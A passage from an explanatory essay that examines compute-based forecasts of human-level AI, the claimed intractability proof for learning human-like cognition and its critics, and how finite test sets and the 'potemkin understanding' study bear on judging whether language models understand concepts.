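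No human reader knows these probabilities, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the judge's progress by a "slowdown" factor. A reader with a slowdown of 50 needs 50 times as much text as the ideal judge, which is roughly 870 or 1,450 tokens in the example. The factor could mean that people draw weaker conclusions than they should from each word, or that they notice only one useful clue in fifty. On average, the two interpretations give the same result.

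The same calculation can be reversed to find the compute a model needs to pass as human over a chosen length of text. The length determines the required reducible loss, and the scaling law converts that loss into compute. If a developer splits compute optimally between model size and training text, the reducible loss depends only on compute C. It is about 814 × (C/6)^−0.1548 with the 2022 constants and 1968 × (C/6)^−0.1783 with the re-estimated ones. The results below are in FLOP.

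| Judge and length of text | Constants of 2022 | Re-estimate of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdown of 50, 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁵ |
| Slowdown of 50, 10,000 tokens | 7 × 10³² | 6 × 10³⁰ |
| Ideal judge, 1,000 tokens | 2 × 10³⁷ | 5 × 10³⁴ |
| Ideal judge, 10,000 tokens | 7 × 10⁴³ | 2 × 10⁴⁰ |

The two sets of constants come from fits to much the same training runs, but choosing one over the other changes the answer by a factor of about 17 in the first row and more than 3,000 in the last. The choice of judge matters even more. Doubling the length requires 49 times the compute with one set of constants and 88 times with the other.

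To estimate the compute needed for "transformative" AI, meaning AI with very large effects on the economy and on science, Barnett and Besiroglu averaged guesses from staff at Epoch. This gave a slowdown probably between about 10 and 289, and a required length probably between about 3,100 and 142,000 tokens. At the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale (a slowdown of 53 and a length of 21,000 tokens), the compute needed is about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP with the constants of 2022 and 3 × 10³² FLOP with the re-estimate. The first figure is over a hundred million times the largest published estimate for a real run, and the second is about half a million times that estimate.

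Such a run would also need far more text than people have written. With the best split of compute, the middle case needs about a thousand times as many tokens as the worked example under the re-estimate, and over a hundred thousand times as many under the 2022 constants. Suppose developers could find only 300 trillion tokens, fifteen times as many as in the example, and used each once. According to the law, even a network of unlimited size would then keep a data penalty of 0.031 nats under the 2022 constants or 0.011 under the re-estimate, and the ideal judge would catch it after about 57 or 166 tokens, respectively. If the law holds, training only on fresh human text will never produce a model that passes with an ideal judge for the length of an article.

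### Whether the estimate is an upper bound

Barnett and Besiroglu offer this figure as an upper bound on the compute needed for human-level performance. If nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, they argue, the model must be at least as competent as the expert. But a model can be that competent without working like a person, as when a program plays Go superbly in a way that no person would. Copying people exactly is therefore harder than matching their performance, so enough compute to copy them should be more than enough to match them. *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, a post about the approach, adds that this is not a prediction that developers will train advanced systems by copying human behaviour exactly.

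The logic seems sound and fits an ability-based account of understanding, though someone with a model-based account could still ask how the model produces its text. Even as a claim about ability, the bound depends on the value of E being correct, on the curve continuing far beyond the data, and on the judge.

E is the level at which a fitted curve flattens out, which need not be the entropy of text. The networks used to fit the curve share a basic design and can read only a limited stretch of text at a time. If that design can never pick up some pattern, the curve will level off above the true entropy, so E will be too high and the true reducible loss will be larger than the formula gives. Suppose the re-estimate correctly predicts a loss of 1.878 for the network in the example, but the true entropy is 1.693, the value from 2022. The reducible loss would then be 0.185 instead of 0.061, and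 the ideal judge would need about 10 tokens instead of 29. Most of that 0.185 would remain however much compute the developer added, so no amount of compute would be a valid upper bound for this kind of training.

The entropy of text is very hard to measure independently. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that a model's loss gives only an upper bound on the entropy. Better models lower that bound without showing how far it can fall. Entropy estimates also "converge extremely slowly" as the amount of text grows, according to *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language* (2026). Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for E, which is half the reducible loss their constants give for the example network.

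Recent estimates still have this problem. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate the floor for web pages from August 2026 at 0.317 nats per byte (about one character), with a range from 0.260 to 0.334. Their texts average roughly 4.7 bytes per token, so the range is about 0.35 nats per token wide, several times the reducible loss in the example. They also compare Kimi-K2-Base, an openly available model with about a trillion parameters, with a floor for a different body of text. The model's loss is 0.638 bits per byte and the extrapolated floor is 0.593, which leaves a reducible loss of about 0.15 nats per token. At that loss, the ideal judge would need about 12 tokens. The comparison with the example is loose, because Kimi uses only a small fraction of its parameters for each token and the texts differ, but it gives no reason to think the older constants were too pessimistic.

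Researchers can measure part of the reducible loss without knowing E by averaging the predictions of several models. The combined prediction usually has a lower loss than the models have individually. This improvement can only come from reducible loss, so it is a lower bound on the models' average distance from an ideal predictor. It leaves out any errors that the models share. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that the part of the reducible loss this method misses shrinks faster than the part it measures as networks grow, but their estimate again relies on an assumed floor. The lower bound is reliable and useful, but the Direct Approach needs an upper bound.

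The curve may also fail when extended. The network in the example already has over sixty times as many parameters as the largest model behind the formula, and forty times as many training tokens. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) fitted the same formula by the usual method to four published sets of training runs, including the reconstructed DeepMind data, then searched for other constants that matched the runs at least as well. When they extended these curves to 300 times the compute of the largest run, the estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Some of this difference came from a fitting method that stops short of the best fit. But on an artificial dataset, the estimates still differed by a factor of about 75 between two curves that both came within 1% of the best possible fit. Most of the compute figures for passing as a human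 author are far more than 300 times the compute of any run behind the formula.

The fit also depends on which training runs are included. In *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026), fits to two selections of runs on Wikipedia text gave values for A of about 4.3 million and 239. Differences in α can partly offset large differences in A within the range of the data, but not necessarily outside it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports that leaving E out of a fit to six public models changed the exponent by nearly a factor of two.

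*Skaling* (2026) proposes a competing formula in which the size and data penalties do not simply add up. When the researchers fitted both formulas to only an L-shaped part of one grid of training runs, the older formula's error on the most distant runs was about six times as large as the new one's. When they fitted the full grid, the two were close. The older formula is still a good guide for dividing compute between size and text, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found this use to be robust. The floor, E, drops out of the calculation of the best division, so developers can plan a training run well without knowing where the floor is, but they cannot use that calculation to measure the distance to it.

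Passing an ideal judge is the strongest evidence of competence, because a model that passes has matched human text in every respect, including its errors. But an ideal judge also catches faults that have no bearing on understanding, such as using semicolons slightly too often, and this raises the compute required to figures like 10⁴⁰ FLOP. A human judge lowers that requirement but makes passing weaker evidence of competence. An expert might read a fluent scientific paper and miss the faulty step in its argument, so the model would pass without being able to do the science. How much slower people are than the ideal judge may also vary by subject, though the method assumes a constant factor.

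Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge most of these weaknesses. They call their bound "soft" and suggest measuring the slowdown with an experiment in which volunteers reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they are 90% sure of its source. They also propose calculating the compute for chess or Go and comparing it with what programs have actually needed. In 2023 they had not yet tested the method empirically. The text accompanying Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which turns the calculation into a forecast in years, warns that the output does not represent its authors' overall view. The compute figures are more than enough if the curve continues, if E is close to the true entropy, and if failing to spot a difference implies competence. They give no lower limit, so human-level systems might need only a tiny fraction of that compute.

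Other researchers have tried to estimate the necessary compute from the brain. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. Over thirty years this comes to about 10²⁴ FLOP, hundreds of times less than the largest published estimate for a training run. Ajeya Cotra, also at Open Philanthropy, used six "anchors" for the compute that training might need, including a human lifetime and the computation in all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history, around 10⁴¹ FLOP. As Barnett and Besiroglu observe, her combined estimate spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected in 2021 that machines and brains work so differently that we can't infer what one needs from what the other consumes. He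 pointed out that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict human-level AI for the year in which computers first used 20 watts. This is a persuasive argument against using the anchors as forecasts. The evolutionary figure could still serve as a rough upper bound, but only for someone who knew how to repeat what evolution did.

### People against models at predicting text

All of these calculations measure the distance from a model to an ideal predictor, and people are not ideal predictors. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, had 60 people guess the next token in passages from web pages, showing them the right answer after each guess. Over 18,530 guesses, they were right 29% of the time on average, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same data. Every player did worse than GPT-Neo-125M, which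 has 125 million parameters, a small fraction of GPT-3's size. Practice made little difference. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses, which took about five hours, scored between 26% and 32%.

Tokens are an awkward unit for people because many are fragments of words. When the researchers counted only whole-word tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. They could not tell whether this was because the fragments had confused people or because the remaining words included fewer rare names, which models predict much better than people do.

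Models are trained to assign probabilities to all possible next tokens, not just to guess the most likely one, so a second experiment tried to estimate the human loss on that task. Since nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 possible tokens, the researchers showed 54 people a passage and two candidates for the next token, one from the original text and one from a small version of GPT-2. Participants rated the probability that a given candidate was the original, choosing from eleven values from 1% to 99%. The researchers used these answers to estimate the probability people would have given the true token, and people again did worse than small models. This result is weaker than the first because it rests on only 120 passages, some participants found the scoring confusing, and the estimated loss is much higher if people are bad at expressing confidence as a number.

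An earlier, widely cited comparison put human perplexity at about 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better. Shlegeris and colleagues traced the human figure to a study in which people rated how human sentences seemed. They reject the figure because the study fitted a curve to the scores of a few weak models and extended it far beyond them to reach a "human" value.

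So a model with 125 million parameters could predict text better than people do without being able to write as coherently. A person needs only one good continuation to write coherently, while a predictor must judge how likely each plausible continuation is, including those found in careless writing or spam. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) suggests that some of the models' advantage may come from storing more general knowledge than people do. It also notes that a model can predict well and still plan badly.

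This makes loss a poor measure of how human-like a model is. People predict text worse than small models from several years ago, and the gap has widened as models have improved. A current model would have to get worse at prediction to match a person. Falling loss does bring a model's text closer to what people write as a population, but no individual has the knowledge or range of styles to match a whole population. Much of the reducible loss may therefore come from things that people also fail to predict, such as the surname of a minor official or the layout of a particular website. A model could match human understanding of falling objects long before it learned such details, or it could learn most of them first and still get falling objects wrong.

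## The claimed proof that human-like cognition cannot feasibly be learned from data

Barnett and Besiroglu offered their compute figures as an upper bound. In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science*, Iris van Rooij, Olivia Guest, Federico Adolfi, Ronald de Haan, Antonina Kolokolova and Patricia Rich argue for a lower bound. They claim to have proved that no feasible amount of computation is enough to learn human-like behaviour from examples, whatever method an engineer uses. They accept that cognition is a form of computation, so unlike Searle they don't object in principle to a program that thinks as people do, but they argue that nobody could find that program by training.

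The claim relies on a technical sense of "intractable". Computer scientists call a method tractable if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. When n is 100, n³ is a million, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. A problem is NP-hard if a tractable method for it would yield tractable methods for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, such as fitting a school's classes into a timetable. Nearly all computer scientists believe that NP-hard problems have no tractable methods, and results of this kind assume so, but nobody has proved it.

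### Dr. Ingenia's task

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like system by machine learning and works under much better conditions than any real engineer. Dr. Ingenia draws examples from a distribution D, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it. The examples contain no errors, bias or irrelevant detail. Dr. Ingenia can use any learning method, including methods nobody has invented yet, and knows that a suitable program exists. Real developers train largely on text scraped from the internet, often without knowing who wrote it or in what situation. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is infeasible even for Dr. Ingenia, it must be infeasible for real developers too.

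A proof needs an exact statement of the task. A situation s is a string of n bits, and a behaviour b is a string of m bits, where m is fixed. B is the set of all m-bit strings, and Bₛ is the smaller set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. K is the greatest length the program may have, and it stands for the memory available. The problem, which they call AI-by-Learning, is as follows. Given K and a way of sampling from D, find a program of length at most K for an algorithm A that, with probability at least δ(n), satisfies

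Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ| / |B| + ε(n)

The left side is the probability that A does something a person might do in a situation drawn from D. The fraction on the right is chance, the probability that a behaviour picked at random would qualify. For example, if every behaviour is a five-character reply made from the 26 letters and the space, there are 27⁵ possible replies, or about 14 million. If a person might give 1,000 of them in some situation, chance is about 0.007%.

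A has to beat chance by a margin of ε(n), and δ(n) is the probability that training produces such an A. Both may shrink as situations get longer, provided they stay "non-negligible", which means at least 1/n^d for some fixed d once n is large enough. With d = 2 and n = 1,000, training could fail 999,999 times in a million, and the one program that succeeded could beat chance by only one in a million. This is far below both human-level and human-like performance.

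The candidate algorithms can be neural networks or anything at least as expressive, and they can all be fast to run. The difficulty is therefore in finding a good one, and the theorem is compatible with human thinking itself being tractable.

### The proof

The proof shows that a tractable method for AI-by-Learning would also solve a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance, which Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, had shown to be NP-hard. Perfect-vs-Chance has no special connection to human cognition, and van Rooij and colleagues call it "somewhat unnatural". It supplies a length k and samples of pairs (x, y), where x is a string of n bits and y is 0 or 1. Exactly one of two statements is true, and the task is to decide which:

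1. Some efficient program of length at most k predicts y from x correctly every time.
2. No program of length at most k, however slow, predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−δ)).

In the second statement, δ is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(n). If δ is 1/2 and x has 10,000 bits, the last term is 1/2¹⁰⁰, so the best short program is practically no better than a coin toss.

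Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a tractable method for AI-by-Learning. We could feed it the samples from Perfect-vs-Chance as if they were human data, with x as the situation, y as the behaviour and K equal to k. We would run the method many times, test each resulting program on fresh samples, and keep the best one. If the first statement is true, a perfect program exists, so each run has a probability of at least δ(n) of producing a program that beats a coin toss by ε(n). If δ(n) were one in a thousand, 5,000 runs would produce at least one such program more than 99% of the time. If the second statement is true, no run can produce one, because the margin over chance that the second statement allows is much smaller than ε(n) for large n.

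The best program's score therefore shows which statement is true, with a small probability of error. The procedure takes polynomial time, so Perfect-vs-Chance would be tractable. That contradicts Hirahara's result, so no tractable method for AI-by-Learning exists. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem.

### What the hard cases look like

An NP-hard problem can have many easy cases, so it matters what kind of data makes Perfect-vs-Chance hard. The data in Hirahara's proof resemble encrypted messages. Each y is a secret bit. A secret-sharing scheme splits it into shares so that certain groups of shares reveal the bit, while any other group reveals nothing. The input x contains all the shares, each encrypted with its own key, and the keys are the same for every input. A program that stores the keys to a revealing group can decrypt those shares and work out y every time,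 but a program too short to store enough keys can only guess.

If each key is a million bits long, a program of slightly more than ten million bits can hold ten keys. A perfect program of that length exists if some group of ten shares reveals the secret, but if every revealing group has more than twenty shares, no program of that length does noticeably better than a coin toss. Telling these cases apart requires finding out how small a revealing group can be, which researchers had already shown to be NP-hard.

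The limit on the program's length is essential to this construction. Hirahara points out that finding a rule that fits the data is easy. In all of these cases, y depends only on whether a fixed selection of the bits in x contains an odd or an even number of ones. Each example gives one equation about which bits belong to the selection. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving simultaneous equations, quickly finds a selection that fits them all. But writing that selection down takes about one bit for every bit of x, which is longer than the proof's limit.

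Dr. Ingenia could therefore solve every one of these cases if K were slightly larger than the length of a single situation. Van Rooij and colleagues describe K as something an engineer can buy more of, and developers have bought a lot of it. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up nearly a million times as many bits as an input of a million tokens at about 17 bits each. The theorem still holds mathematically because AI-by-Learning includes every value of K, but this proof gives no reason to expect difficulty for a learner with that much spare memory.

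According to Hirahara, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant observed in 1984 that, under cryptographic assumptions, some efficiently computable rules are infeasible to learn even when the learner's program can take any form. A good cipher produces output that nobody can predict without the key, so a method that could learn any kind of data would break the cipher. A forum post, *The subset parity learning problem*, presents a similar idea as a guessing game. One player writes down a suitably random circuit, and the other sees only samples of its inputs and outputs. Under standard assumptions, no tractable method lets the second player reliably predict the circuit's outputs.

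So van Rooij and colleagues are right that, for some data, no feasible learner can succeed. Their conclusion also requires human behaviour to be data of that kind.

### From the theorem to "decoys"

Van Rooij and colleagues draw conclusions much broader than the theorem. They infer that nobody can build human-like or human-level cognition in practice, and that any system made in the next few decades or so will be at best a decoy that only superficially resembles a mind. They write that however much AI improves, it will be "off by light-years, wrong in exponentially many situations".

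They reason that developers make every real system either with a tractable method or by stopping a longer one early. Neither approach can solve an intractable problem, so the system must make many errors, and nobody can keep those errors small. They extend this argument to individual capacities such as language, reasoning and perception, which also deal with an unlimited range of situations. Building a mind piece by piece would not help, they add, because a tractable way to build and combine the pieces would be a tractable method for the whole, which their proof rules out. If a current system seems human-like, they say, nobody has tested it critically enough.

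Two of the six, van Rooij and Guest, repeated the claim in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in the journal *Current Directions in Psychological Science*. They cite the 2024 paper for the view that AI systems are decoys and cannot realistically approximate human cognition in a reliable, domain-general way. They warn psychologists not to mistake such systems for theories of cognition or for minds, but they welcome research on the scope and limits of computational models. The term "domain-general" means the claim does not rule out a program that matches people at one narrow task, which the 2024 paper also allowed for, giving chess as its example.

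They also dispute the claim, which they attribute to some AI companies, that human-level AI is inevitable. They say that anyone who calls success inevitable needs a tractable procedure that provably leads to it, and that nobody has one. This is a fair reply to a claim of certainty, but it has little force against someone who only thinks success is likely, since engineers often succeed without a proof that they will.

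The step from the theorem to decoys has a more serious problem. In the technical sense, a method fails to solve a problem if it fails on some of the cases, even if it succeeds on all the cases that anyone cares about. In 1992 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that a very small training problem is NP-complete, which means that it is NP-hard and its solutions are quick to check. The problem is to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit can classify every example in a labelled set correctly. Noguer i Alonso and Pacheco Aznar (2026) stress in *The Mathematics of AI Winters* that this is a worst-case result and doesn't make every practical case hard. Developers now train networks with many billions of weights, and large networks often fit their examples perfectly. If the argument for decoys were sound, a parallel argument from Blum and Rivest's result would show that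 feasible training never fits a network to its examples.

### Whether the theorem is about people

Guerzhoy, who also replied to the octopus argument, makes the more basic objection that D changes its meaning partway through the proof. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce D as the distribution of human situations and behaviours. In the reduction, however, Dr. Ingenia's method receives samples from Perfect-vs-Chance, which can come from any distribution that a computer can sample efficiently. The paper's appendix therefore assumes a method that learns "regardless of the distribution". A method might learn human behaviour very well and still fail on encrypted secrets. It could not then be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so the proof's contradiction would not follow.

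The theorem can therefore be read in two ways. If D can be anything, the proof works, but AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning any tractable function from examples, and computer scientists have known since Valiant's work that some of those functions are unlearnable. If D is human behaviour, AI-by-Learning is about learning human-like cognition, but nobody has reduced Perfect-vs-Chance to that problem.

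Guerzhoy checks the argument by applying it to other tasks. Since the proof uses no fact about people, one can replace human behaviour with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and leave the mathematics unchanged. Classifying those photographs should then be intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. He adds an easier example in case someone objects that the task really is intractable and the developers were lucky. The easier task is to sort images by whether their average brightness is below or above 128, on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can do this by averaging the pixel values, and the rule is certainly learnable. The argument would make this task intractable too, so it must contain an error.

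Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that measuring brightness isn't a domain-general capacity. They say that capacities such as language have no fixed set of problems, so trivial computations can't model them. This is a real difference between language and measuring brightness, but their proof doesn't use it. To rule out Guerzhoy's examples, they would need a new proof that works for general tasks but not for narrow ones.

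The mistake is to infer that one problem is hard because the class it belongs to is hard in general. Guerzhoy compares this to satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a set of variables meets a list of logical conditions. SAT is NP-complete in general, but a fast method exists when every condition involves only two variables, so we can't call a particular list intractable without checking whether it is of this kind. Human behaviour is likewise one particular distribution, and nobody has shown whether it is easy or hard to learn.

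Human behaviour has a lot of structure. Chess players make legal moves, people mostly write grammatical sentences, and the images they look at have regularities at several scales. A learner with suitable inductive biases can use this structure. Guerzhoy's example is the convolutional network, the design behind the 2012 ImageNet result. It applies the same small filters across the whole picture, which suits photographs because an object looks much the same wherever it appears. He accepts that people may never find the right biases for a human-like system, but a proof of intractability would have to show that no feasible learner has them.

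A 2024 report on van Rooij's work, published on the Dutch language and literature website Neerlandistiek, qualifies the theorem as holding "without additional assumptions on the class of models". A good inductive bias would be such an assumption. Children are some evidence that good biases exist, because they come to behave as people do after limited experience. That doesn't show that engineers can find those biases, since evolution had hundreds of millions of years to produce them.

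Repairing the proof would require a mathematical definition of the distribution of human behaviour. This is hard because small changes to a situation can alter what people do. *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (2025) describes a 2017 experiment in which people made very different moral judgments about a runaway trolley in virtual reality than they did when they read about it. Someone who encoded both versions as the same situation would get a different set Bₛ from someone who encoded them as different situations.

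Another possible repair is to find an unlearnable part within human behaviour. People can follow algorithms, such as encryption, so some of what they write should be as unpredictable as a cipher. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms, because their working memory is small and they need pen and paper for long calculations. The algorithm may be easier to learn if the data include the intermediate steps on the paper, and the task becomes unnatural if they don't. For instance, no system could predict messages encrypted with a secret one-time pad, which is a random key as long as the message and used only once. Other people couldn't either, so a system that fails at this is no further from human understanding than they are.

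Guerzhoy concludes that the theorem gives no lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make Dr. Ingenia's task easier than a real developer's, but having to handle any data distribution may make it much harder. He doesn't claim to have shown that training can produce human-like systems, and he agrees that nobody has proved that it inevitably will.

### What the theorem would say about distance

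If someone repaired the proof and showed that no tractable method learns human behaviour, we still wouldn't know how far any existing system is from people. Intractability describes how the number of steps grows as n increases, not how many steps are needed at a particular n. If a method takes 1.0001ⁿ steps, the number grows exponentially, but it is less than three at n = 10,000 and about 3 × 10⁴³ at n = 1,000,000. Van Rooij and colleagues say that situations of real-world complexity already require astronomical resources, but their theorem doesn't specify the n at which this begins. People also deal only with situations of limited size, since nobody can take in unlimited information in a lifetime.

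Being wrong in exponentially many situations sounds like a large distance, but it can be a very small one. If a situation is a string of 100 bits, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible situations, or about 10³⁰. Imagine a system that gets 2⁶⁰ of them wrong, which is more than a billion billion errors. If all situations are equally likely, the probability of an error is

2⁶⁰ / 2¹⁰⁰ = 1/2⁴⁰

or about one in a trillion. A system that met one situation every second would make an error about once in 35,000 years. Real situations are not equally likely, so the same number of errors could also cover everything that people ever encounter. The number of errors alone doesn't tell us which.

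Van Rooij and colleagues also make a stronger claim, which would imply a definite distance between current systems and human-like cognition. They say that existing systems fail to meet even the theorem's low bar, which is to match human behaviour noticeably better than chance. Results on predicting human text are strong evidence against this. Writing is a human behaviour, and we can treat the text so far as the situation and the next token as the behaviour. In the comparison by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-3 predicted the exact next token 56% of the time, while a random choice among about 50,000 tokens would be right 0.002% of the time.

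Random choices would score higher under the formal standard, because it accepts any token that a person might have written. Even so, they would reach 56% only if about 28,000 of the 50,000 tokens were acceptable at a typical position. GPT-3's score would also rise under that standard, since some of the guesses counted as wrong were things a person might have written. Models have become better at predicting text since GPT-3.

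Predicting tokens is only a small part of what people do, but van Rooij and colleagues also apply their theorem to language alone. Even if token prediction made up just 1% of all situations, a system that succeeded at it would perform above chance overall, provided it did no worse than chance on the rest.

A program can meet the theorem's standard without any training. In the example of five-character replies, chance was 0.007%. If a person might say "I see" in just one situation out of a hundred, a program that always prints "I see" would beat chance more than a hundredfold. In Perfect-vs-Chance, by contrast, always giving the same answer gains nothing in the hard cases, because the secret bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Almost any regularity in behaviour is enough to beat chance, and human behaviour is full of regularities, so it is not one of the hard cases, at least for the theorem's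 standard.

A single system can't fail the formal standard, because "non-negligible" describes how the margin over chance changes as n grows, while an existing system has a maximum input length and a fixed margin. At n = 1,000, even a margin of one in a billion equals 1/n³, which is consistent with a non-negligible function. The claim that today's systems fail the test therefore needs evidence other than the theorem. Van Rooij and colleagues do cite experiments in which AI systems behaved differently from people, but the value of that evidence doesn't depend on the theorem.

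## What a finite set of questions can show

Like nearly all tests of AI, the experiments that van Rooij and colleagues cite against current systems consist of a limited number of questions. Someone who understands a subject should be able to answer far more questions about it than anyone could ask. So anyone who concludes from a score that a system understands falling objects is making a claim about questions it was never asked. Statistics can justify that inference if the questions are a random sample. For exams given to people, the justification is instead what teachers know about how people go wrong.

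### Random questions from a stated scope

Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, proposed a definition of understanding that a test could check. Their account is purely ability-based, since they hold that looking inside a system adds nothing useful to knowing how well it answers.

They begin with a scope, which is a set of questions together with the probability of drawing each one. "Arithmetic" is too vague to be a scope, because we expect more of a Fields Medal winner than of a tenth-grader. A procedure that picks two numbers between zero and a million and one of the four basic operations does define one. Each answer receives a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 counts as ridiculous. "I don't know" may be ridiculous as an answer to 1 + 1, but it is a very good answer to a famous open problem. A system understands the scope if it meets both of these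 conditions:

average score ≥ PG

probability of a ridiculous answer ≤ RID

PG is the passing grade, for example 0.7, and RID is a very small number, for example 0.001. Under this definition, a system can pass despite ordinary mistakes on hard questions, which we also forgive in people. It fails if one answer in fifty is absurd, even if most of its answers are brilliant.

Nobody can ask every question in a large scope, but random sampling puts a limit on how often the system would be ridiculous. If the true rate of ridiculous answers is r, the probability of getting none in n independently drawn questions is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for r gives the 95% upper bound:

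r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. A system that answers 3,000 random questions without a ridiculous answer therefore has an upper bound of 0.1% on its rate of ridiculous answers. If its true rate were higher, it would get through 3,000 questions without one less than 5% of the time. The bound doesn't depend on the size of the scope, which can even be infinite.

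A few ridiculous answers raise the bound. If none of 10,000 answers is ridiculous, the bound is 0.03%, but if three are, Leyton-Brown and Shoham's method gives 0.094%. Estimating the average score takes fewer questions. If a system averages 0.9 on 1,000 questions, its true average is at least 0.875 with 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 1,000 questions for estimating the average and 10,000 for bounding the rate of ridiculous answers.

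The cost rises quickly when the failures that matter are rare. If people have to grade the answers at $10 each, 10,000 answers cost $100,000, and the developer has to pay again after retraining the model. Bounding the failure rate at one in a million would take about three million answers without a failure, or $30 million. A small test will also usually miss a rare fault. If a system gives an absurd answer once in 10,000 questions, a test of 3,000 random questions has a 74% chance of missing the fault. A tester who looks for absurd answers may find one much sooner, but that shows only that the fault exists, not how common it is, because the tester didn't choose the questions at random.

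The bound also applies only to the scope the questions came from. If all 3,000 questions about falling objects concerned whole numbers of seconds, LOOK-UP could pass, and the bound would hold for such questions but not for the times missing from its table. If the scope were an hour of sensible conversation, Block's table of conversations would pass too, and Leyton-Brown and Shoham would have to accept that it understands.

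Most published tests don't have a stated scope. Their makers collect questions that already exist or are easy to grade, so a test can cover some topics much more than others. *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) used features inside a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to identify the concepts each benchmark covers. In every benchmark it examined, a small number of heavily covered concepts dominated the average. A score of 90% on such a test might mainly reflect performance on a few topics and be a poor guide to most of the subject.

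Leyton-Brown and Shoham judged in 2024 that language models did not understand any non-trivial scope. They supported this with an example of bad answers but did not report running their own test at full size, so their verdict is an informed opinion about that year's models.

Leyton-Brown and Shoham also suggest a way to use fewer questions. Suppose half of a scope is multiplication and half is literature, and the system supplies an unambiguous procedure for multiplying, such as a piece of code. The examiner can check the procedure once and use all the remaining questions on literature, where each then counts for as much as two to four questions drawn from the whole scope. This works only if the system actually used the procedure and would use it every time. They acknowledge that they assume both.

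### Correct definitions and failed uses

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tests roughly the assumption that a good explanation predicts good use. A school exam contains a few dozen questions, far too few for the statistics above, yet we trust it. The paper argues that this works because people's misunderstandings tend to be consistent. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get all haikus wrong in the same way, so one or two questions expose the mistake.

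Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function that marks every possible example as valid or invalid. One interpretation, f*, is correct, and people hold only some of the incorrect ones. A keystone set is a smallest set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is f*. For a haiku, asking for a definition might be enough. If a language model can have interpretations that no person would, it may answer the whole keystone set correctly and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built to impress Catherine the Great.

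"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. They then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly, by judging whether something was an example, producing an example under set constraints, and editing a text so that it became an example or stopped being one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly but completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, then agreed that it didn't rhyme.

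The published "potemkin rates" are 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. An online critic objected that the scoring inflates them. For classifying, this is right in one sense, because the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. Mancoridis and colleagues doubled that error rate so that pure guessing, which would be wrong half the time, would score 1. The doubled rate is how often a model would have to guess to make that many errors if it knew the answer the rest of the time. The paper didn't double the other two rates, so the models did fail about 40% of the time at producing and editing.

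Some of those failures may have little to do with the concept. A game-theory prompt could ask for a three-by-three table of payoffs with exactly four Pareto-optimal outcomes and no repeated numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash failed every game-theory task of this type, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet made no mistakes when it wrote examples of psychological biases. Each of those results depends on only about ten answers. In classification, models did worst on psychological biases, where the "correct" answers were majority votes by three psychologists on posts from a Reddit forum called AmIOverreacting. A model could disagree with such a vote without having misunderstood the concept.

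The bigger gap is that nobody gave the same tasks to people. Mancoridis and colleagues argue from selected examples that a person who understood the concepts wouldn't fail in these ways. But students often memorise a definition and can't apply it, so a definition alone is a weak keystone for people too. When the researchers added several classification questions to the keystone set, success on the larger set predicted later success only slightly better. This result is stronger than the headline rates, and it suggests that the models' mistakes were scattered, so getting some questions right did little to predict success on the next ones.

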